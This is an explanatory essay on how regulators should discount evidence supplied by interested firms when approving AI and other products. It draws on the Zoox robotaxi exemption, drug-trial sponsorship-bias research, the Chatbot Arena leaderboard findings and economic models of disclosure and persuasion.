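# How regulators should weigh industry-supplied evidence when deciding on AI deployment

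## Why do regulators depend on evidence from the firms they regulate?

Many products, such as medicines and aircraft, may reach the public only after a firm has satisfied a government agency that they are acceptable. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now fall under similar rules, including software that looks for disease in medical images, self-driving vehicles and, in a few places, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. An agency deciding on such a system needs evidence about what the system does, and most of that evidence comes from the firm seeking permission or from trade associations that support it. This evidence is often good and sometimes the only evidence available, but the people who supply it will make money if the agency believes it.

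A US decision of July 2026 shows how far this dependence can go. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, builds an electric robotaxi without a steering wheel or brake pedal. Federal safety standards assume a human driver, so Zoox needed an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before it could charge passengers. In August 2025 it applied for relief from parts of eight standards. The Federal Register notice, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), describes the evidence NHTSA had, which was the application, nine appendices on safety, and Zoox's replies to a round of questions from the agency. The public could read only redacted versions because Zoox had claimed that parts were confidential. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption, effective 31 July. The docket lists nine supporting documents, all from Zoox, including an owner's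 manual, an emergency response guide and an airbag label.

Outsiders sent in 120 comments, but they had little to argue about except Zoox's own documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the application and, in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, expressed confidence that Zoox had proved its case. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, opposed it. In *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), the department complained that Zoox had given too little detail on the roads, weather and traffic in which the vehicle can drive safely. It had no robotaxi to test, so it based its case on what Zoox's documents left out.

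Zoox was the *applicant*, meaning the firm or group that asks a regulator for permission, an exemption or a lighter rule. An *interested party* is anyone who gains or loses by the decision. Here that covers Zoox, its rivals, the Chamber and the unions, whose members include public transit workers.

### Why the firm writes the file

The most obvious reason is that the firm holds the evidence. Zoox has the vehicles, the source code and the records of every test drive. Economists use the term *information asymmetry* when one side of a dealing knows much more than the other about the thing at stake, and a regulator facing a new machine is usually the side that knows less. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reported that, in the month of the grant, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles because the software might fail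 to detect heavy smoke. An outsider with a redacted application would have struggled to find that flaw.

The gap may be even wider for the most capable general-purpose AI models, or *frontier models*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a safety test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

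Testing can also take many vehicles and years. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, using a US rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is roughly e^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no worse than that of human drivers, this chance must be no more than 5% when *r* is the human rate. The fleet must therefore drive about 3/*r* miles, or 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

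No regulator will run that test itself, and a firm with 105 vehicles can't do it before launch either. The 2,500 vehicles a year that NHTSA now allows Zoox could cover the distance in about six months at the same demanding pace. Dalton argues in *Comments of the R Street Institute in RFC on Zoox Petition*, a submission from a free-market think tank, that exemptions let a regulator gather real-world safety data in a controlled way, and the six-month estimate supports this. But passengers and other road users bear the risk while the data come in.

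Some laws deliberately make the applicant pay for the evidence. The clearest example is the European Union's chemicals law, REACH. Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) is headed "No data, no market". *Registration*, from Ireland's regulator, the Health and Safety Authority, explains that a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must collect information on the substance's properties and uses, assess the risks, and send a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency before putting it on the market. Larger tonnages require more data. The dossier also covers how people and the environment may be exposed to the substance, according to *What it takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier*, from the industry's trade body, Cefic.

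It makes sense to require companies to supply the data. The company profits from the chemical and knows it best, and the threat of being unable to sell it gives the company a reason to study it. Under the older European rules, public authorities had to assess the thousands of chemicals already in use, and they assessed very few. But a duty to supply data does not guarantee that the data are good or that outsiders can see them. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, wants stricter information requirements at registration and objects that the agency withholds the names of companies that have not met their obligations.

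### Who has to prove it, and how well

REACH places the *burden of proof* on companies, as the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance puts it. Whoever bears this burden must supply the evidence, and loses if it is insufficient. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before the regulator may decide in the applicant's favour. Courts routinely distinguish the two. A prosecutor and a civil claimant both carry the burden, but the prosecutor has to meet a much higher standard. In regulation people tend to confuse them, which matters because an agency can put the whole burden on a firm and still set the standard so low that any well-organised file meets it.

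Zoox applied under the rule in eCFR's *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*. The applicant must provide a detailed analysis of how the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and must give reasons why an exemption would serve the public interest. NHTSA denies an application that lacks "adequate justification". The rule doesn't define that phrase as a number of miles or a level of confidence, and the applicant may offer "other arguments" alongside test results. So the agency largely decides in each case how much proof is enough. The same is true of other regulators with similar tests, one of which refused a driverless-truck exemption in 2024 and granted it in 2026.

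The list of required tests also omits results that show the vehicle's overall safety is lower than the standards achieve. An applicant must submit any results that show higher overall safety, and any that show where the vehicle fails a particular standard. NHTSA can ask about lower overall safety, and knowingly false statements are a crime, but the list leaves the agency to find out whether such results exist.

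### Need, benefit and safety

Applications mix three kinds of claim, and outsiders are much better placed to check some than others.

A *need claim* states that the product is required because there is a gap, such as too few drivers, that nothing simpler would fill. Its truth depends on wages, vacancies and the available alternatives. These are facts about the world outside the firm, so government statisticians, customers and unions can often check them at least as well as the applicant can. The exemption rule contains a narrower need claim, that compliance would prevent the sale of an equally safe vehicle. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, issued in 2026, lets the applicant meet this requirement by asserting it, discussing where the vehicle departs from the standards, and justifying the claim that the vehicle is equally safe. This makes the need claim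 nearly the same as the claim about safety.

A *benefit claim* is the applicant's assertion that the product will do good, through fewer crashes, cheaper rides or more freedom for people who cannot drive. Whether it is true depends on what would have happened without the product. The firm has its own trip and crash records, while police forces, insurers and public agencies hold much of the data needed for comparison, so independent researchers can test the claim if the firm releases its records. Before launch, the claim is mostly a forecast. It can also be broader than the product under review, as when the Chamber urged NHTSA to consider the benefits of automated vehicle technologies in general.

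A *safety claim*, that the product will not do unacceptable harm, is the hardest for an outsider to check because it depends on how the product behaves in rare and bad conditions. Checking it requires the product itself, the logs and the failed tests. Evidence of benefit can't substitute for evidence of safety. A robotaxi that crashes less often than human drivers might still trap its passengers when it does crash. An average crash rate would not reveal that risk, which was one of the unions' objections to Zoox.

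### How the route to market decides what the agency sees

Permission comes in several legal forms. They differ most in what the agency has in its hands on the day the product goes out.

| Form of permission | What the firm does before launch | What the agency then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Submits evidence on the product and waits for a yes | A file on the whole product, with answers to the agency's questions |
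| Exemption | Asks for release from an existing rule | A file centred on the points where the product breaks the rule |
| Notification | Files or publishes set information, then goes ahead unless the agency objects | The items that the law lists |
| Self-certification | Declares that the product meets the rules | A declaration, while the data stay with the firm |
| Voluntary agreement | Offers access on terms it has negotiated | Whatever the firm agreed to show |

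Medical AI falls under prior approval in the United States. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, after its maker ran a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The study showed the FDA how the program performed in the kind of clinic that would use it. Most AI devices take a lighter route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new study in patients. The FDA therefore knows much less about how a device performs in patients when it clears one through 510(k) than it did when it authorised IDx-DR.

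Driverless vehicles are an even better comparison, because Zoox has tried both certifying its own vehicle and applying for an exemption. American carmakers ordinarily certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not certify any. Zoox announced in July 2022 that it had certified its robotaxi. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which summarizes the agency's investigation at its close, describes what followed. Publicly available material suggested that the vehicle might not comply, and NHTSA had to issue an order to learn the basis for Zoox's certification. The agency opened a formal inquiry in March 2023, inspected two vehicles, and sent Zoox a report in December 2024 listing multiple apparent violations. Zoox then applied for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. NHTSA granted it in August 2025 on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles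 met the standards.

Self-certification had thus put the burden on the agency, which took more than two years to establish what a firm seeking an exemption must admit when applying.

Yet the exemption process also leaves a gap, because a vehicle's equipment, not its driving software, determines whether it needs an exemption. A fully self-driving vehicle that keeps its human controls needs no NHTSA approval (Carrier Management, 2026). Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle lacks equipment such as a brake pedal, and the eight standards involved cover glass, lamps, brakes and crash protection. No federal performance standard covers the driving software. NHTSA is still developing the first such standards, partly through a three-year, $5 million consortium announced in its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

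NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceed what the waived standards demand, but that the agency still wanted assurance about the automated driving, according to Claims Journal. NHTSA is seeking that assurance after launch, through extra reporting requirements, operating permissions it can widen or narrow, and the power to withdraw the exemption. In its new guidance, the agency also suggests, but does not require, that companies provide a system's test mileage, past injuries and any outside assessments. Its strongest demands for evidence concern the hardware, although much of the public worry is about the software.

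The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements for access to frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026 executive order under which companies may choose to give the government access to a model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. State laws require developers to publish their safety frameworks but differ on whether an outsider must check them. Brundage and colleagues find that even a developer that lets outside testers in can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

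### Two ways to get it wrong

An agency that rejected all evidence from industry would lose the best available data. It would have had to decide on Zoox's application without design documents, test results or an account of how the vehicle behaves in an emergency. Most of the remaining evidence would have come from other interested parties, who have their own reasons to slant it and usually know less than the applicant.

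If an agency accepts a firm's evidence at face value, it in effect lets the firm decide its own application, because the firm chooses the tests, the comparison and which results to report.

Relying on firms' evidence for years can lead to *regulatory capture*, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because a rule matters a lot to each firm and very little to each citizen, so firms organise to influence it. Capture can happen through jobs in industry for former officials. It can also happen less visibly through reliance on industry's information, because staff who read applicants' files all year may come to see the problem as applicants do, even if no one acts in bad faith.

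The Zoox record could support either suspicion of regulatory capture or reassurance against it. NHTSA announced the grant under a headline about cutting red tape, and it promises in its guidance to seek an applicant's input on the conditions of an exemption to avoid burdening it unduly. But the agency also forced Zoox to explain its certification, inspected the vehicles and made the company withdraw a public claim. The outcome alone cannot establish capture, because a decision that pleases the applicant may simply be correct. It is easier to determine whether anyone outside the firm and the agency could have checked the evidence. Zoox's file was redacted, so outsiders could check it only in part.

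## Do studies paid for by industry reach different results?

Outsiders cannot fully check a firm's evidence, which matters more if such evidence often misleads. Medicine is the best place to find out how often it does, because companies, governments and universities often test the same drugs, and researchers have compared their results for decades. On average, studies sponsored by a company report better results for its product than other studies do. This tendency, whatever its cause, is called *sponsorship bias*.

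*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. They gathered 75 papers, each of which compared drug or device studies paid for by industry with those paid for by others, and pooled the comparisons that used compatible measures.

Lundh's team expressed the difference as a *risk ratio*, here the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For results that favoured the product's effectiveness, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. So if 50 in every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), which would mean 67 in every 100 sponsored studies if the figure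 for other studies were again 50. The team rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

Only four papers covered harms, and the confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might be anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely as other studies to report favourable safety results. This uncertainty is a problem for an agency concerned mainly with safety.

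Two earlier papers gave figures that look much larger. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), a review in the BMJ, combined 18 comparisons and reported an odds ratio of 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51) for outcomes favouring the sponsor. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so for common events an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the matching risk ratio. If 50 in 100 independent studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 implies that 80 in 100 sponsored ones are, a risk ratio of 1.6, which is still well above Cochrane's later estimate. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003), in JAMA, covered 370 trials. Investigators recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with nonprofit funding and 51% of trials with commercial funding.

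### Bad methods or good products?

Trials run by companies are mostly no worse in method than other trials. Reviewers usually judge a trial by whether its organisers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the next assignment from recruiting staff, kept patients and doctors from knowing who received what (*blinding*), followed patients to the end, and reported the outcomes they had promised. Cochrane found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies on four of these points, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, with a risk ratio of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50). None of the 13 studies in the BMJ review that had analysed methods reported that industry's were poorer.

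Larger budgets probably help industry-funded trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a late-stage industry trial. The mean for trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research was about £1.3 million. Companies seeking approval also know that an agency will review their work.

In their review, Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard risk-of-bias checks cannot explain the gap in results between industry-funded studies and others. One likely reason is that these checks do not cover the choice of research question or the studies that never reach the reviewer. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told the University of Sydney that researchers had no validated way to detect such subtle biases.

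A more charitable explanation is that a company about to spend $21 million on a trial will choose a drug it expects to work. Its trials would then have better results even if everyone involved were scrupulous. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors.

Her figures for the antidepressant paroxetine show how the method works. In trials sponsored by paroxetine's maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded on the drug and 23% on placebo, a difference of 2 points. Both groups of trials compare the same drug with placebo, so Oostrom attributes the extra 14 points to sponsorship. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the alternatives in the trial,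 when its own manufacturer was involved. Wyeth was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding.

The charitable explanation is partly right, since Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs. She also found that they choose weaker drugs to test them against. A simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials therefore mixes real differences between products with bias. But a gap remains when sponsored and independent trials compare the same drugs, and the choice of drugs can't explain that gap. Timing also explains little of it, since the effect shrank by only 15% when Oostrom excluded all trials from before a drug's approval. However, most of her data concern antidepressants, and the effect was not statistically significant for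 antipsychotics alone.

Other research has found a much smaller gap, or none. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, including Lundh, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. These studies compared trials within the same meta-analysis, so the trials addressed much the same question. Commercial trials exaggerated treatment effects by 5% on average, but the interval ran from a 15% exaggeration to a 6% understatement. The team then separated studies of funding alone, which showed no clear difference, from studies of the risk that the funder had influenced the trial. Trials with a high risk of influence exaggerated effects by 12% (3% to 21%). The team had planned this split in advance, but asks others to confirm the result.

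Cardiovascular research does little to settle whether industry funding affects results. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no association between industry involvement and effect size, but only 12% of the trials lacked industry funding, leaving few for comparison.

Oostrom's and Nejstgaard's results may conflict less than they seem to. Oostrom's effect was 39% for sets of drugs that included at least one trial without a company sponsor, and 83% when she compared only trials with different company sponsors. A researcher who sorts trials into commercial and non-commercial groups Wyeth's trials with Eli Lilly's, and their opposite biases could cancel out. Either way, an agency learns more by asking who controlled a study's design, analysis and publication than by asking only who paid for it.

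A count of highly cited trials loosely fits this reading. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 funded jointly by industry and others (80%). The difference may instead arise because outside funders prefer riskier questions.

### How a well-run trial can still mislead

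A sponsor can favour its own product by choosing a weak comparator. In 1999 Helle Krogh Johansen and Peter Gøtzsche described trials of fluconazole, a Pfizer antifungal drug, in cancer patients. Most of the patients given amphotericin B for comparison took it by mouth, although the gut absorbs it poorly. Random assignment and blinding do not correct for a weak comparator. The choice of comparator may also explain part of the gap between industry-funded and other trials in newer fields. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, against 67% of the others. When the researchers analysed trials with an active comparator separately from those with a placebo or no comparator, the difference was not significant in either group, although differences are also harder to detect in smaller groups.

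A company can also get a favourable result by choosing which outcomes to emphasise after the trial. GlaxoSmithKline's trial of paroxetine in depressed teenagers, known as Study 329, was published in 2001 as evidence that the drug worked, but the article relied on measures that the company had not specified in advance. When independent researchers later reanalysed the raw data, they found that paroxetine was no better than placebo on any of the efficacy outcomes in the original plan, and that it had serious harms that the article had played down.

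Companies can also change the statistical method. The FDA judged two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, numbers 309 and 317, to be negative. The only article to publish them pooled their results and used a different method to handle patients who had dropped out. Its abstract featured the pooled result, which was statistically significant, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, recalculated the pooled result with the original method and found no significant effect, so pooling alone did not account for the published result.

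These cases overlap with *selective reporting*, showing the regulator or the public only some of the tests, outcomes or analyses carried out. The best measurements of it come from antidepressant trials, because companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA when they seek approval for a drug. Erick Turner and colleagues took a complete list of trials from the FDA's files and searched the journals for each one. Their first study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), covered 74 trials of 12 drugs in 12,564 patients. The 2022 follow-up added 30 trials of four newer drugs in 13,747 patients.

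| Drugs and FDA verdict | Trials | Journal agreed with FDA | Journal version looked positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Older, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer, positive | 15 | 15 | n/a | 0 |
| Newer, negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Of the 51 published trials of the older drugs, 48 (94%) appeared successful, while the FDA's reviewers saw 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The published results also overstated the size of the benefit, by 32% overall and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs. Turner's team could not tell whether companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

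Reporting has since improved. In their follow-up, Turner and colleagues found that 47% of negative trials of the newer drugs were reported honestly, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials, slightly different from the original 3 of 36.) The inflation in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standardised scale, and disappeared when they used a stricter rule about which doses to include. In the time between the two groups of drugs, medical journals and then US law began to require companies to register trials in advance. Turner's team thinks these rules played a major role, but also mentions lawsuits and bad publicity. Five of the six unpublished newer trials concerned a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits can greatly affect the average.

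Selective publication also accounts for most of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom measured. The effect shrank when she added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after journals began to require trial registration. Differences in trial length, dose and patients explained little of it. Other sponsors also leave trials unpublished. *How Much Participant Outcome Data Is Missing from Sight* followed 308 trials from a German ethics committee, and 141 of them were never published. Commercial funding was more common among the published trials.

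The antidepressant record is encouraging for regulators in one respect, because the FDA received the plans before the trials began and the results of all of them afterwards. It could therefore see results that journal readers could not. NHTSA may have to ask for unfavourable results on overall safety, so its position is closer to that of a journal reader.

A study can report all its results accurately and still draw a misleading conclusion from them. The JAMA study of 370 trials adjusted for how well each drug had worked and for its side effects. Commercially funded trials still had 5.3 times the odds of recommending the new drug (2.0 to 14.4), so the researchers suspected biased interpretation. Cochrane also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).

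*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. The independent studies found larger effects, but 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others. The difference in conclusions fell just short of statistical significance. An agency can largely avoid being swayed by favourable wording if it reads the results and ignores the summary.

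Ghostwriting is harder to guard against, because readers don't know who wrote the paper. In 2000 a toxicology journal published a review under the names of three outside scientists, which concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on another paper by having staff write it, while outsiders "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

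The journal did not retract the review until late 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). Two researchers had asked for the retraction that July, and the editor said nobody had complained to him directly before. By then other publications had cited the review 614 times. The editor also objected that the review had relied on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies although other studies existed. According to the retraction notice, summarised by Nestle (2026), Monsanto may also have made undisclosed payments to the authors. A US government spokesman said the new official assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the article (The New Lede, *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

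Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replies that the acknowledgments properly credited the company's scientists and that regulators worldwide have independently found glyphosate safe when people use it as directed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) want the journal to reverse its decision. They include academics, consultants and an employee of the adhesives maker H.B. Fuller. For 25 years, readers thought the retracted paper was the independent judgment of three outside experts, when Monsanto had helped to write it. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer.

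### What is known about AI research

AI research has no equivalent of the Cochrane review. Recent studies have measured industry funding and connections, which is easier than finding out whether they change results.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged industry funding. About 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no declared funding. The researchers did not examine whether the findings favoured the funders. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers research on language processing, the field behind chatbots, and found a conflict of interest in one in three papers. It does not establish whether the conflicts affect the research.

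The most detailed evidence comes from the neighbouring field of social media research, where several of the same companies control the data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recent enough that the journal's rules required disclosure. Only 20% of the articles disclosed any such tie. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

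Bak-Coleman's team also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on users who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. The team could not show that funding caused this, since researchers may seek out companies that already share their interests. If funding did cause it, checking individual papers would not reveal the bias, because each paper could be sound even if too few people studied the platforms' own part in the harm.

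Firmer evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a policy, undisclosed at the time, that let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Scores depend partly on chance, so the best of many tends to overstate the model's quality. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered several versions of their own on the site and gained ranking advantages even when the models were identical or nearly so. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period they studied.

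Some policy advice has also come from people with undisclosed business interests. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. *Pitfalls* itself argues for regulation, and it doesn't show that these interests changed the advice.

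Medical AI may be the first area of AI where researchers can properly test for sponsorship bias. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) catalogued the published evidence on 173 commercial products. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* used authors' employers, funding and declared interests to judge whether each study was independent of the vendor. Researchers could use such records to compare the accuracy that vendors and independent teams report for the same product, much as Oostrom compared the same drugs under different sponsors. For now, the reasons to expect sponsorship bias in AI results come mostly from experience in medicine and a few documented episodes such as Chatbot Arena.

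## How much should a regulator discount what an interested party says?

Sponsored studies favour the sponsor on average, but an agency has to judge each study individually. How much it should discount a study depends on how the firm got the result and why it chose to show it. The agency can calculate the discount using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

The rule is simplest to state in odds. The agency multiplies its starting odds that the product works by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing this evidence if the product works divided by the chance of seeing it if the product doesn't. Suppose a working product passes a test 80% of the time (the test's *power*) and a useless one passes 5% of the time (its *false-positive rate*). A pass then multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16. An agency that started at even odds should now be 94% sure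 that the product works.

Suppose the firm ran five independent tests and submitted only the best. A working product will almost certainly pass at least one, and a useless product will do so with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The factor falls to about 4.4, and the agency should be only 82% sure that the product works, even though it sees the same document as before. With twenty tests, the factor would be about 1.6 and the agency should be only 61% sure.

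Seeing the other four results could completely change the agency's conclusion. Each failed test multiplies the odds that the product works by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If one test succeeded and four failed, the combined factor is about 0.03, and an agency that started at even odds should be 97% sure that the product is useless.

The agency often won't know how many tests a firm ran. If it thinks one test and five tests are equally likely, a pass multiplies the odds by 6.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 87%. A firm that really ran only one test loses some of the credit it deserves because other firms might have run more. Honest firms therefore have a reason of their own to want a public register of tests.

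The starting odds matter too. If only one in ten products of this kind works, a pass on a single test raises the agency's belief that the product works to 64%, but a pass reported as the best of five tests raises it only to 33%.

### When silence counts as bad news

Under some conditions a firm will reveal facts it could have hidden, so the agency doesn't have to guess them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold any fact but can't misreport one, and suggested that a regulated firm is in a similar position with its regulator.

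Suppose ten firms sell products with safety scores from 1 to 10, one firm at each score, and each can prove its score. If none of them disclose, the agency can only assume the average, 5.5, so the firms with 6 or more have a reason to disclose. The silent firms now average 3, which prompts those with 4 and 5 to disclose, then the firm with 3, then the firm with 2. Only the firm with a score of 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure, and the agency can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It can happen without a law requiring disclosure, as long as the agency assumes that a silent firm has the lowest possible score.

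The argument depends on the agency being able to tell when a firm is holding something back. As Milgrom put it, the buyer has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that half of all firms have never measured their score, and the agency can't tell which. Its best estimate for a silent firm is then about 4.6, so a firm with a score of 5 still discloses, but firms with scores from 1 to 4 can stay silent, and the worst product on the market passes for one slightly below average. A firm that expects a bad score can also skip the test, so that it has no result to withhold. The agency can prevent both by requiring the test and keeping a record of every test that firms begin.

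Unravelling also requires that disclosure does the firm little harm. Zoox claimed confidentiality for parts of its application. A firm with an excellent product might do the same to protect its designs from rivals, so outsiders can't treat a redacted page as proof of bad news.

Limited time is another obstacle. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that every fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. An agency with few staff and a long dossier to read is in much the same position.

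Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, add that the decision-maker must know which facts matter and what the interested party wants. A regulator new to a technology may fail to notice that a crucial test is missing. The regulator must also be free to act on its suspicion. It can refuse an application when evidence is missing if the applicant bears the burden of proof, but if the regulator has to prove harm, the firm can safely withhold that evidence.

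Firms may even withhold good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that when the audience already has some information, announcing a modest achievement can make the sender look weak. They tested this by checking whether academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. Requiring everyone to disclose solves this problem because disclosing then doesn't make anyone look too eager.

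### Assurances, and tests that the applicant designs

Many statements in an application are assurances or forecasts that nobody can yet check. A firm that wants approval whether or not its product is good will give the same assurance either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the assurance shouldn't change the agency's belief.

Claims that can't be verified can still be informative when the two sides want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the better-informed side will in effect report only a broad range in which the truth lies, and that its reports are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

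Suppose an agency wants to allow a firm one vehicle per point on a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Only the firm knows its score, and it always wants ten more vehicles than the agency would choose. If the agency believed exact figures, the firm would inflate them. But the firm can credibly say whether its score is above or below 30. The agency then allows 65 vehicles or 15, the middle of each range. A firm with a score of exactly 30 wants 40 vehicles, which is equally far from both, so no firm gains by naming the wrong range. If firms always wanted 25 or more extra vehicles, the agency couldn't believe anything they said about their scores.

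Some applications fall between mere talk and hard proof because lying in them is penalized. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) models senders who can combine talk that carries no penalty with statements that carry a penalty if false. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* argues that evidence can be useful even if a party could fake it, because how hard it is to produce depends on how the party has behaved. A careful operator can copy its maintenance log, while a careless one has to forge one and risk prosecution. The log therefore deserves more weight than a promise to maintain the vehicles.

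A firm can also gain by choosing the test, even if it reports every result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but may design it in any way. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The design that produces the most convictions flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent. She is right in 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

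An applicant can do something similar by choosing an easy benchmark or, like some drug companies, a weak comparator. A higher standard of proof makes this much harder. Suppose 30% of products are safe and the agency approves only those it is at least 95% sure about. The applicant then needs a test that passes no more than about 2.3% of unsafe products. The agency would approve about 32 products in 100, of which one or two would be unsafe. But the agency must hold to that standard even when a product that is 60% likely to be safe seems worth approving. Real applicants have less freedom than the prosecutor because no firm can design a test with whatever error rates it likes. An agency can remove most of the opportunity to choose a favorable test by specifying the test itself.

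### Two advocates or one investigator?

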